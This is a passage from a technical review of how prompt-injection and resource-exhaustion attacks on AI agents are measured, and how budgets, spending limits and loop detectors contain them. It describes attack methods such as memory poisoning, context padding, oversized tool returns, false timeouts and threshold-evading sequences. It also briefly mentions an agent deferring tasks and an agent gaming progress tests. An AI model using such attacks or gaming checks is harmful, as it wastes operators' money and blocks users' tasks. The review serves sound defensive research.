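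Test designers also have to decide how to score runs that fail for technical reasons. *MetaPI* (2026) counts these as unsuccessful attacks in its main score. This keeps crashes from inflating the hijack rate, but a crash caused by the attack still counts in the agent's favour.

The table shows how these scores treat three kinds of availability harm, assuming the agent never does the attacker's task.

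| Score | Agent stalls | Agent quits | Agent finishes at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | Attack failed | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | Task failed | Task failed | Task completed |
| InjecAgent, main score | Left out if the next step is a needless repeat | Attack failed, or left out if the reply is empty | Not visible |
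| AgentLAB, attack success rate | Attack failed | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| MetaPI, main score | Attack failed | Attack failed | Attack failed |

### Hijack rates and lost work

An attack's hijack rate gives some indication of how many user tasks it keeps the agent from completing. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compares five attacks with clean runs of the same tasks. Agents completed fewer user tasks under all five, and attacks with higher hijack rates tended to lower completion more, because doing the attacker's task can get in the way of the user's.

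Counting only goal hijacks can be misleading. On Llama 3.3 70B, two attacks had similar hijack rates, but the agent's completion rate for user tasks was 11.4 percentage points higher under one than under the other. The original AgentDojo results, on models from 2024, show similar differences between models.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
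|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63% | 54% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 29% | 26% |

The attack hijacked GPT-4 Turbo more than twice as often as Claude 3 Opus, yet the share of user tasks completed fell more for Claude 3 Opus. Command R+ was hijacked least often by far, but it failed three-quarters of its tasks even without an attack, and a model that can't complete the user's task often can't complete the attacker's either.

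### Tests that include denial as an aim

AgentDojo's researchers tried five texts meant only to stop the agent, but in a side experiment. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) goes further by listing denial of service as one of six aims an attacker might have. The paper presents b3, a benchmark from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute. Its denial-of-service category includes excessive resource use, blocked operations, early termination, malformed output and "content hijacking", in which the model talks only about a subject the attacker chose.

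Each b3 test captures an agent at one point in its run. It contains everything the model would receive in a single call, a place to insert the attack and a rule for scoring the reply. The researchers built ten scenarios, each with three levels of protection, and collected 194,331 different attacks through an online hacking game. They used the 210 most effective attacks to test 34 models.

Only one of the ten scenarios aims to deny service. In it, the attacker plants an entry in a chat assistant's long-term memory to make it talk about nothing but Winnie-the-Pooh. This is an availability attack because the user can't get a useful answer. But a single model call can't show a loop, a growing context or a large bill. Bazinska and colleagues also state that they didn't consider the models' usefulness or speed.

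One proposal is to model longer attacks as a chain of snapshots, each capturing the agent at one moment, and to use the lowest score in the chain to estimate the overall risk. This suits an attack that succeeds only if every step works. It wouldn't capture an attack that runs up a large bill, where the damage is the total cost of all the calls.

### The coverage audit

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) checked which kinds of attack the best-known public benchmarks cover. They took 932 papers from early 2023 to the first half of 2026 from a database of language-model security research. They used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks on deployed models. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 distinct attacks.

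The researchers classified 507 attack types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims, which are to bypass safety training, hijack the system and its tools, extract information or disrupt the service. The six columns are techniques, such as direct instructions, disguised text or instructions planted in outside material. The researchers then read each benchmark's documentation and marked the cells it covered.

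The three main benchmarks, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench (which tests whether models produce harmful content), together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells, and three more benchmarks covered no others. None of the six covered service disruption, although the papers described 103 distinct attacks in that category. Such attacks appeared in 49 papers, compared with 712 for jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to ignore its safety training.

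The 25% figure weights every cell equally. The benchmarks cover about 80% of known attack types, because most of those types fall in the covered cells. The empty row is empty under either count. Any errors Gemini made in sorting the attacks wouldn't change that, because people assigned the benchmarks to cells by hand.

Only two of the audit's six benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test agents. The audit leaves out b3, which appeared about seven months earlier, and AgentLAB. It also overstates the gap by listing correct answers among the measures missing from all six benchmarks, although AgentDojo checks whether the agent has completed the user's task. Its finding that none of the six measure cost or delay is better supported.

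### A hundred invented runs

Suppose a tester attacks an agent 100 times. The agent does the attacker's task in 2 runs. It finishes the user's task normally in 58 runs, finishes it at ten times the normal cost in 25, and stalls in the other 15. The attack success rate is 2%, but another 40 runs show possible availability harm.

Utility under attack is 83%, assuming the agent doesn't also complete the user's task in the two hijacked runs. The 15 stalled runs lower this rate, but the 25 expensive ones count as ordinary successes. If the tester followed InjecAgent and discarded the stalled runs as invalid, the attack success rate would be 2 out of 85, or 2.4%.

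Suppose the host adds a detector that ends a run when it finds suspicious text. It ends both hijacked runs, all 15 stalled runs, 20 of the 25 expensive runs and 28 of the 58 normal runs. In the table, a normal or hijacked run costs 10 cents, a stalled run reaches a $1 limit, and a run the detector ends costs 5 cents.

| Outcome of 100 attacked runs | No defence | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
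| Hijacked | 2 | 0 |
| Finished at normal cost | 58 | 30 |
| Finished at ten times the cost | 25 | 5 |
| Stalled | 15 | 0 |
| Ended by the detector | 0 | 65 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 0% |
| Utility under attack | 83% | 35% |
| Total cost | $46.00 | $11.25 |

The detector eliminates the hijacks and cuts the cost by three-quarters. But an attacker who only wants to stop the agent now succeeds in 65 runs instead of 17. If the tester reported only hijacks and cost, the detector would look like a clear improvement.

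### Defences that stop the work

Real defences can have the same effect. With the AgentDojo detector that cut GPT-4o's task completion under attack to 21%, attacks succeeded 8% of the time. AgentDojo also tested a filter that limits the agent to tools it chose before reading any outside text, so an agent that only has to read email can't send any. Attacks succeeded about as often with the filter, 7.5% of the time, but GPT-4o completed 56% of its tasks.

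*AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from under 10% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attack adapted to the defence still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

The task completion rate without an attack shows how often a detector stops legitimate work by mistake, but not how often it stops that work when an attacker deliberately triggers it. Testers therefore need to measure completion both with and without an attack.

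A model can also get a good hijack score by being cautious. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. But according to the records, the agent often put off payments when the details were incomplete, so it may have avoided hijacks partly because it did less. To reduce this effect, the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification.

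### Separating attacks from ordinary failures

Agents sometimes fail without being attacked, as they did in 15.3% of the main emulated tests in *Breaking Agents*. Testers therefore need to run the same tasks without the attack, using the same model, tools and limits. Suppose that in 100 of these clean runs, the invented agent finishes 94 normally, finishes 2 at ten times the normal cost and stalls in 4. The attack then accounts for about 23 of the expensive runs and 11 of the stalls, or 34 of the 40 suspicious runs.

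The choice of reference also changes the amplification factor. The attacked runs cost $46.00, which is 4.6 times the $10.00 that 100 normal runs would have cost. But the 100 clean runs cost $15.40 because a few of them also went wrong, and compared with those, the attacked runs cost only about 3 times as much.

In AgentDojo, GPT-4o failed 31% of its tasks without an attack, and between 31% and 33% under three of the four attack texts in one comparison. Those three texts changed the failure rate by at most about two percentage points, but a report that gave only the failure rates under attack might suggest that each text disrupted a third of the tasks. Only the fourth text, the benchmark's main attack, made a clear difference.

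Repeated attempts make the comparison harder. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measures how often at least one of N attempts hijacks the agent. This is a sensible way to represent a persistent attacker, and an agent is unlikely to carry out the attacker's chosen task by accident. Ordinary failures, however, add up over repeated attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing a task without an attack, the chance that it fails at least once in four runs is

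1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

A tester who allows four attacked attempts should therefore allow four clean ones too.

### Caps and averages

Most tests limit how long an agent can run. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, gives every agent a fixed number of turns and a maximum cost in dollars. Such limits keep testing affordable, but when a run reaches one, the recorded resource use is only a minimum. The agent in *OverServe* that made 40 calls would probably have made more if its host hadn't stopped it.

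In the invented example, the stalled runs cost $1 each because that was the limit. If the tester raised the limit to $5 and the stalled runs used all of it, the total for the 100 attacked runs would rise from $46 to $106 with no change in the attack. A report should therefore give the limit and the share of runs that reached it. Repeating some of those runs with a higher limit would show whether they end on their own.

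Averages can hide rare but very expensive runs. Suppose 99 runs under attack cost 10 cents each and one costs $50. The mean is about 60 cents, which would also be the result if the attack made every run six times as expensive. The median is 10 cents, as it would be if the attack had no effect. The operator needs to know about the $50 run, but if such runs occur once in a hundred, a tester who does only 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing them.

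Evaluations would be more useful if they reported the cost of the most expensive run and the share of runs that cost more than a stated amount. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that 51 of 69 attacked sessions with known prices cost more than 10 cents, far more than any normal session cost. The maximum alone would not have shown that high costs were common under attack.

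### The attacker's effort

An attack that works on the first try is more worrying than one that needs hundreds of paid trials. Some newer tests measure how much effort an attack takes, though mainly for hijacks. *AutoPI* (2026) reports attack success for different attacker budgets, and AgentLAB counts turns. Against Qwen-3, attackers needed an average of 4.6 turns to talk the agent into a malicious task and 8.5 to build one out of harmless-looking steps.

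When an attack aims to raise the victim's bill, evaluators can compare the attacker's spending directly with the victim's loss. In the invented example, the 100 attacked runs cost about 31 cents more per run than the clean ones. If the attacker spent $50 developing the attack, the victims' extra costs would exceed that amount after about 160 runs. An attacker who wants to hurt a competitor may be willing to spend more than the victim loses, but the comparison helps distinguish an attack that anyone could afford from one that works only in a well-funded laboratory.

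### The case for hijack scores

Hijacks can cause much worse harm than a wasted run. InjecAgent's attacker instructions include transferring $3,000, unlocking a front door and sending out medical records. If the two hijacked runs in the invented example had each transferred $3,000, the victims would have lost $6,000, compared with about $31 in extra running costs for all 100 runs. For an agent with access to money or private data, a 2% hijack rate could matter more than all the stalled and expensive runs together.

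Hijacks also have a clear success criterion. A program can check whether the money moved or the email went out, and the result rarely depends on how long the tester is willing to wait. For availability attacks, testers have to decide how much extra resource use counts as harm and when a slow run has stalled. The criterion is less clear when a language model judges the results. INFUSE checked its judge against models from other companies, human reviewers and simple automated tests.

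These are good reasons to keep the hijack score, but not to use it alone. An agent that only searches public web pages and writes reports has little for an attacker to steal, so its operator may have more to lose from missed reports and large bills.

### A minimal set of measures

Iyer and colleagues argue that a benchmark for service disruption should record tokens, delay and cost alongside correctness, and should state the resources available to the attacker. Also recording hijacks and the share of runs that reach a limit would cover the problems above. Every measure except the attacker's resources needs several clean and several attacked runs of each task.

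| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Hijacks | Share of runs in which the agent did the attacker's task |
| Completion | Share of user tasks done correctly, with refusals, stalls and runs ended by a defence counted separately |
| Cost | Total tokens and money per run, with the median, the maximum and the share above a stated amount |
| Time | The same figures for elapsed time, and the share of runs that missed a deadline if the task has one |
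| Limits | The caps on steps, time and money, and the share of runs that reached each one |
| Attacker's effort | Access needed, number of trials and money spent |

Evaluations should count the cost of every model call. Chen and colleagues include calls made by their defence and during recovery from an interruption. If these calls were left out, a host could appear to save money by moving the work to a second, uncounted model. Tests of a shared service should also measure how much the attack slows the service for other users.

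Much of this information already exists. INFUSE stores a record of every action, and the full conversations from AgentDojo's tests are public, so others can count the calls in them. The main extra expense is repeating the tests. At AgentDojo's 2024 prices, running all the clean and attacked cases five times on GPT-4o would have cost about $195. Longer tasks on current agents could cost much more, but a tester could repeat only a random sample of them.

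## How much protection do budgets and limits give?

A budget that the host enforces well caps the bill even when an attack looks like ordinary work, as the truthful status checks in *OverServe* do, but it can't ensure that the agent finishes its task.

### What each limit controls

A host can limit steps, tokens, time or money. Each limit leaves the attacker something to exploit.

| Limit | What it controls | What an attacker can still do |
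|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | The length of a loop | Make each call very large |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model handles | Use slow tools or paid services |
| Time | The wait | Cause many fast or simultaneous calls |
| Money | The bill, where the host knows the prices | Cause delays and costs the host can't price |

A step limit is a poor substitute for a limit on tokens or spending, because total input can grow much faster than the number of calls.

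A limit's protection also depends on what it counts. Docker Agent, a program for running agents, has a time limit that counts only the time its agents spend working. Docker's *Budget* explains that a session would otherwise run out of time while the user was reading or typing. A task with a real deadline would also need a limit on clock time. Docker Agent's money limit doesn't count spending on any model without a listed price, such as one on a private server, unless the developer enters a price. The program shows a warning, but the limit won't stop that spending.

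### Limits in common frameworks

Some frameworks limit every run unless the developer changes the setting, and others set no limit until the developer asks for one.

| Software | Limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns with tool calls | None |
| Claude Agent SDK | Dollars | None |
| Docker Agent | Dollars, tokens or working time | None |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | Rounds through the agent's graph of steps | 25 |
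| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 in a late-2025 version |

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* recommends a budget for agents in production, although the SDK (a package of code for building agents) doesn't set one. The LangGraph figure of 25 rounds comes from LangChain, which makes the framework. In a simple agent that alternates between the model and its tools, that allows about 12 rounds of tool use. OpenAI's *Runner* reference confirms that the OpenAI SDK has a default limit, and Tessl, which hosts a copy of the documentation, gives it as 10.

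A default limit can be too low for legitimate tasks. LangChain notes that complex graphs may reach the limit naturally, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. A developer who copies that number also gives an attacker 40 times as many rounds as the default allows.

Some counters also restart during what a user would consider the same job. In the Claude Agent SDK, a message waiting in the queue when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new turn with a fresh count. Docker keeps its budget counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them even if the user resumes an old conversation. These resets resemble one of several kinds of misplaced limit that Hou and colleagues found, in which an inner limit leaves an outer loop unbounded.

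Docker and Anthropic count sub-agents' spending towards the main budget. If each sub-agent had its own budget, an agent could increase its total budget by starting more of them.

### Why the host must check before the next call

The host has to enforce the limit because an attacker's text can influence the model but can't change a counter outside the model. The host also has to check at the right moment. Docker Agent checks between turns, so a run can exceed its limit by as much as one turn uses.

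Suppose a run has a $1 limit and has already spent $0.95. The next call has $0.04 of input and could produce up to $0.16 of output. If the host checks only whether spending has reached $1, it will allow the call, and the total could rise to $1.15. To prevent this, the host can reserve the highest possible cost in advance and allow a call only if

S + R + q ≤ B,

where S is the amount already spent, R is the amount reserved for calls in progress, q is the most the next call can cost, and B is the budget. Here, $0.95 + $0.20 exceeds $1, so the host refuses the call. After each call it does allow, it releases whatever part of the reservation the call didn't use.

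Reserving money before each call stops some calls that would have fitted within the budget, because the amount reserved can exceed the actual cost. Khan tested a library that reserves money this way and found that its default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. An adaptive method reduced the median reservation to 2.11 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens directly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

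Agents that share a budget can also overspend by checking it at the same moment. If $0.30 remains, two agents can each see enough money for a $0.20 call and together spend $0.40. When Khan recreated this problem, a program without a lock on the counter exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while one with a proper lock stayed within budget in all 30. For a single agent, a four-line counter enforced the budget as well as the full library did.

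The host also needs to know the maximum cost of a call. Khan excludes reasoning models from the library's guarantee because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output cap may not cover. For these models, Khan treats the library as a backup to the provider's own controls on reasoning.

### A smaller bill but a stopped task

An agent that reaches a limit usually stops without finishing. In the OpenAI SDK, exceeding the turn limit raises an error, although OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how a developer can return a prepared message instead. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the agent's output or its last tool result after this error, even though some of the work seemed complete. One version of Anthropic's documentation advises allowing an extra turn for the final reply, because a run can otherwise end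 without one.

A budget limits how much an attacker can add to the bill, but it also lets the attacker stop the task by using the budget up. If a task normally costs c and the host stops it at B, an attacker can add at most B − c to the bill, apart from any overshoot. Trying to add more than that stops the task before it finishes. Lowering the budget reduces the largest possible bill, but it reduces the amount an attacker has to waste to stop the task by just as much. For a task that normally costs 10 cents, an attacker has to waste 90 cents to reach a $1 limit, but only 10 cents to reach a 20-cent limit.

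A limit on each run doesn't limit the company's total bill. With a $1 limit, a thousand poisoned jobs could still cost $1,000. A limit on the whole account would cap the total, but then a few poisoned jobs could use up the allowance and stop everyone else's work. Separate limits for each customer or type of job would contain the damage.

### Four limits used together

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues combined four limits, which the host checks before it sends a tool return to the model. They tested three settings.

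| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in input since the previous turn | 5,000 tokens, or 2× the first input | 10,000 tokens, or 3× | 50,000 tokens, or 10× |
| Tool turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total calls | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

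The growth check catches sudden jumps in the context. If pₜ is the input at turn t, the growth is gₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. Under the moderate setting, the host stops the run if

gₜ > 10,000, or if gₜ > 3p₁ and gₜ > 2,000.

The 2,000-token minimum keeps a session with a very short first input from triggering the check too easily.

In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped every attack under every setting. A replay shows when a limit would have ended the session, but not how the attacker would have adapted or whether the user's task would have succeeded.

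The growth check provided most of the protection. Without it, the host stopped four of the six attack designs between the fourth and sixth turns instead of at the second. A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, stopped all six designs with no false alarms in 1,050 legitimate runs. It acted at turn 4.67 on average, compared with 2.33 for a version of the growth check, and let through 26.1% of the attack, compared with 5.1%. A developer could therefore get much of the protection from a fixed ceiling alone, but would lose somewhat more to each attack.

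The moderate growth check itself stopped two of the 1,050 legitimate runs. Those runs used simulated tool returns and lasted at most eight turns, so they don't show how often the check would stop longer runs.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote six attack sequences in which the attacker knows the moderate thresholds and stays below the growth check. Each one reached another limit instead. The most expensive one cost $0.105, over the $0.10 limit, because the host stopped it only after the turn that crossed the limit. The sequences were simulated, with no agent or live attacker.

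The researchers also tested the limits on working agents. The host stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and the provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two. In a separate setup, the host stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 legitimate tasks finish. Those tasks took only four steps each, too few to reach the moderate limit of five tool turns in a row.

### Long tasks that the limits interrupted

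The same setting failed on longer work. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 60 legitimate runs of 8 to 12 steps each. The call limit interrupted every run at the sixth turn, because it allows only five tool turns in a row, regardless of the agent's progress.

The researchers then changed the call limit to account for how fast the context was growing. The new version interrupted none of the 60 runs, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the unchanged $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven of the legitimate runs.

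This is good evidence that the fixed call limit was too crude, but weaker evidence that the new limit is safe. The researchers used the same 60 runs to design it. The 41 recordings hardly test the new limit, because the growth check stopped 40 of them first and the limit on context size stopped the other. The fixed call limit had stopped four of the six sequences written to avoid the growth check, so an attack with short, slow calls might continue under the new rule until it reached the cost limit.

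Zhang and colleagues also tried releasing money in stages. The agent started with $0.10, and its total budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 once the host had verified enough progress. Claims of progress from the model or its tools didn't count. Comparison runs had a fixed budget of $0.10. Both groups had the same 24 tasks, each with ten milestones, and the researchers turned off the other three limits.

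| Result | Fixed budget | Staged budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cost limit | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The staged agents could spend up to 60% more, so the result doesn't show that checking progress helped. A fixed budget of $0.16 might have done just as well. The fixed budget used was too low for a typical task. The median staged run cost $0.114, which was more than the fixed limit, and all nine interrupted tasks had reached nine of their ten milestones.

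The order of the runs also seemed to matter. Each policy went first on half of the tasks. The fixed budget stopped eight of the 12 tasks where it went first and one of the 12 where it went second. The provider had cached 14.7% of the input when the fixed budget went first and 42.7% when it went second. Cached text costs less, so some tasks may have finished only because of the discount. A limit in dollars can therefore give different results for the same work, even without an attack.

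### One-time budgets for each subtask

When a single budget covers the whole task, an early attack can use up money the agent needs later. *Bounded Autonomy*, published by Chen and colleagues in November 2026, gives each subtask its own budget. A customer-service request, for example, might have separate budgets for finding an order, checking whether the customer can return it and issuing a refund.

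The defence works as follows:

1. Before the run, the host creates a fixed map of the subtasks, the order in which they can happen and the tools each one may use. The model can change its plan within a subtask but can't add new subtasks with budgets of their own.
2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it a token budget once. Restarting, retrying or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget.
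3. Before each model call, the host reserves enough tokens for the full input and the longest allowed output. It charges the actual use afterwards and returns the rest.
4. The host checks a trusted record, such as the order database, to decide whether the subtask is complete. It then passes only a short set of facts to the next subtask instead of the full conversation.
5. If the budget runs out or the agent seems stuck, the host may restart the subtask from its last verified state. All such recoveries share a pool containing 10% of the tokens for the whole run, with at most three attempts. Nothing refills the pool.

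The host keeps a ledger in which the total never changes:

total cap = spent + reserved + left in subtask budgets + unassigned + left for recovery.

An attacker can trigger a recovery, but the agent then draws on tokens that were already part of the total.

Reserving tokens requires giving a subtask a larger budget than it will normally use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls with inputs of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each produces 1,000 tokens of output, for a total of 12,000. If each call could produce up to 16,000 tokens, the third needs a reservation of 20,000 on top of the 7,000 already used. The subtask therefore needs a budget of 27,000, and an attacker may be able to waste much of the extra 15,000.

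To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues recorded normal runs and found the largest amount that any subtask in each run needed. They took the 95th percentile of those amounts, adjusted it using runs they had held back, and added a 2% margin. They made a separate estimate for each combination of model and type of work, and every subtask within a combination gets at least that amount. A simple lookup can therefore have as large a budget as the hardest subtask, which lets an attacker waste more resources on easy subtasks before reaching the limit.

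### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, most of them in airline, retail, telecom and banking customer service. The comparison agent had the same map of subtasks but none of the new budgets, completion checks or recovery.

The defence did little harm without an attack. On Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent completed 76% of the tasks with or without the defence, which raised token use by 0.2%. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent completed 86% with the defence and 83% without it, and token use was 1.4% lower with the defence. Differences were larger within each type of task. On Qwen, the completion rate fell from 69% to 64% for retail tasks and rose from 90% to 100% for airline tasks, but there were only 39 retail and 20 airline tasks.

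The researchers then tried three attacks, each at four strengths. The first added up to 512 KiB of repetitive text to a single tool return. The second put 128 KiB of padding into the context up to four times. The third replaced up to four tool calls with false timeouts. The table shows Qwen's results without an attack and under each attack at its highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Change in tokens | Tasks completed, without → with defence |
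|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | 76% → 76% |
| Oversized return | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 percentage points lower |
| Repeated padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% → 48% |

The defence was much more consistent than the percentages suggest. Under all three attacks, the defended agent used between 15% and 19% more tokens than in its own clean runs. The reduction was large for oversized returns because that attack had raised the undefended agent's token use about fivefold. Four false timeouts had raised it by only 22%, so there was little extra use to remove.

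The false timeouts lowered the completion rate far more, from 76% to 43% for the undefended agent. The defence raised it only to 48%.

Under the heaviest padding attack, the defended agent completed 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for the undefended one. At the three lower strengths, the defended agent did about as well or slightly better. In the heaviest case, the budgets limited token use but also seem to have stopped tasks that the agent could have finished with more tokens. An operator who values a completed task much more than the extra 62,000 tokens might prefer no defence in that case.

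The pattern was similar for DeepSeek. The defence cut token use by about 74% under the largest oversized returns, 14% under the heaviest padding and 8% under the most false timeouts. The DeepSeek agent also completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it at the highest strength of each attack.

### How much recovery helped

Without the recovery pool, the defence would have stopped most of Qwen's attacked tasks across all four strengths of each attack.

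| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated padding | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Oversized return | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Recovery added 37, 41 and 24 percentage points, respectively. Strict budgets without recovery could cause more task failures than the attack itself, since the undefended agent still completed 57% of tasks under the heaviest padding.

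Recovery worked least well against false timeouts. Agents completed 59% of the subtasks that entered recovery under that attack, compared with 77% for padding and 81% for oversized returns. A fresh start can remove a huge page from the context, but it doesn't help if the tool fails again. Under all three attacks, agents used less than 40% of the recovery pool, so a larger pool alone probably wouldn't have saved most of the failed tasks.

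The researchers removed only recovery, so it is hard to tell which other parts of the defence mattered. The host also limits the size of tool results and shortens the history between subtasks. A size limit alone might have stopped much of the damage from a 512 KiB tool result, but the researchers didn't compare it with the full defence.

### What the defence takes for granted

The token guarantee assumes that the attacker can't alter or bypass the host. Every model and tool call has to pass through the host, which must hold the access keys itself. Otherwise the agent can spend money outside its limit, as in the $453 Codex case. The host also needs accurate token counts and a provider that enforces the maximum output. If a call exceeds its reservation, the host ends the run only after the money has been spent.

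Some tasks are much easier to check than others. A host can look up whether an airline booking exists or a refund went through, but it can't look up whether an agent has found the best explanation for a scientific result. If it relies on the agent's own judgement instead, an attacker who misleads the agent can also make the check give the wrong result.

The attacks in the Bounded Autonomy tests were mostly fixed in advance, with the same text used across tasks and only its size or the number of repetitions changed. A real attacker could keep each return small enough to avoid suspicion, or save the interference for the last subtask, when the agent has already used most of its tokens. The total cap would still hold if the host worked properly, but completion rates could be lower than in these tests. The tests did give the attacker one advantage, because the padding arrived in a message labelled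 as the user's, which a tool's operator normally can't send.

Both studies offer good evidence that a host can contain costs on the kinds of tasks they tested, but much less evidence that the agent will keep working when someone designs an attack around its limits.

### Setting a budget for open-ended work

Customer-service requests are fairly predictable, but Chen and colleagues still used 354 training tasks to set their budgets and repeated the process for each model and type of work. A request to improve a codebase or investigate a company has no fixed list of subtasks, and two runs may use very different amounts of resources even when neither is under attack.

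Past runs can provide a starting point for setting a limit, but a single limit protects less when normal costs vary more. Suppose a company's coding jobs have a median cost of $0.40, but one in twenty costs more than $4. A $4 limit would stop 5% of legitimate jobs and still let an attacker raise the cost of a typical job tenfold. A $1 limit would keep an attacker from raising that cost to more than two and a half times the median, but it would stop many more legitimate jobs.

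A staged budget could help if the host can check some of the work along the way. A coding agent might start with $1 and receive more when a test that used to fail now passes. The host would have to choose the tests and keep the agent from changing them, or the agent could get more money by passing a meaningless test. The first stage also has to cover work done before any test passes, such as an hour spent finding the cause of a bug.

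When a program can't check the work, a person could decide whether the agent should continue. Docker Agent offers to continue when it reaches its iteration limit, but not when it reaches its budget. A limit that offers to continue suits a long job that someone is available to review, while a limit that ends the run suits an overnight job for which the owner has a firm maximum.

The host could also set aside enough money for one last call without tools, in which the model reports what it has found and what remains. If the host saves files as the agent works, the user can resume from them later. The attacker would still have delayed the task, but the user wouldn't have to pay for all the work again.

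## Can a stuck agent be recognised before its budget is gone?

A budget stops a runaway agent only once the agent has used all of it. A host that noticed the problem sooner could save most of the budget. In the earlier example, a run starts with 2,000 tokens and gains 1,000 with every tool return. Forty calls use 860,000 input tokens, but the first twenty use only 230,000 and the first six only 27,000.

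Loop detectors check for signs that an agent is repeating itself or making no progress. They don't help against a single enormous tool return, which causes harm before anything repeats. Defending against it requires a size limit or the context-growth alarm described above.

### What the halting problem does and doesn't rule out

No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This result, known as the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The usual proof starts by assuming that a test exists that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the test on itself and does the opposite, running forever if the test predicts it will stop and stopping if the test predicts it will run forever. The test is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

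The proof rules out a test that works for all programs, but many particular programs are easy to judge, which is why static scans of agent code can find loops that have no limit. A host can also stop a run without predicting whether the agent will finish. For example, it can count the agent's calls and refuse any after the 40th.

In some cases a host could even prove that a program will never stop. Suppose the program has a finite memory, uses no randomness and receives nothing from outside. Its complete state at step t then determines the next state:

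sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ).

If the same complete state occurs twice, everything that followed it the first time will follow again, and the program will loop forever.

Agents almost never meet these conditions. The host adds each call and result to the context, so the state differs even when the agent repeats a call. The model also picks tokens partly at random, and the page or job it is checking may change in the meantime. A repeated call is therefore evidence that the agent is stuck, but not proof. If agents had an independent 10% chance of trying something else after each failure, about 12% would still be repeating the same call after 20 failures, and each of those would still have a 10% chance of trying something else next.

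### Identical calls

The simplest detector counts how often an agent calls the same tool with the same arguments in a row. The personal assistant OpenClaw has such a guard on by default, according to its *Tool-loop detection* page. At the third identical call, the guard adds an instruction for the model to change its approach. At the 20th, it refuses the call and ends the turn. The coding agent OpenCode can ask the user for approval after three identical calls. The *LoopDetector* in AG2, a framework for building agents, issues a warning after three.

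This rule catches an agent that keeps reading the same file:

read(config, lines 1–100) → read(config, lines 1–100) → read(config, lines 1–100)

It misses an agent that changes an unimportant detail each time:

read(config, lines 1–100) → read(config, lines 1–101) → read(config, lines 1–102)

The rule can also raise a false alarm. A tool that fetches the next page of results may need no arguments, so every call looks the same even though each one returns something new. The *Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, avoids this by comparing results as well. It flags an agent after four identical pairs of action and result, or three if the action ends in an error each time. It also compares the agent's written thought before each action, so an agent that rewords its thought on every try might escape detection. AtomCode blocks a repeated call only if the output was the same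 and nothing changed the state of the work in between.

Comparing results reduces false alarms, but a malicious tool can evade detection by varying the results it returns. The agent in *OverServe* made 36 status checks that took no arguments. OpenClaw's rule would have ended the run at the 20th, if the checks were consecutive and the tool wasn't exempt. OpenHands' rule wouldn't have counted the checks as repeats as long as the version numbers in the replies kept changing.

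### Near-identical calls

A stricter detector ignores differences that don't matter. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from many providers, lets them define for each tool which calls count as the same, as OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* explains. A developer can strip out capital letters and spaces in a search, or compare only the command and folder in a command-line call. This catches

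search("Cats") → search(" cats ") → search("CATS")

but misses

search("cats") → search("felines") → search("house pets").

Choosing the right fields requires knowing the tool. A detector that ignores page numbers will catch an agent following an endless series of padded pages, but it will also stop an agent that has a good reason to read 30 pages of results.

### Cycles over several steps

An agent can also go round in a circle without ever making the same call twice in a row. To find a circle of m steps, a detector checks whether each call matches the one m steps earlier, and whether this holds for several rounds. OpenHands does this for circles of two, and flags an agent when two pairs of action and result have alternated for six cycles. It would catch

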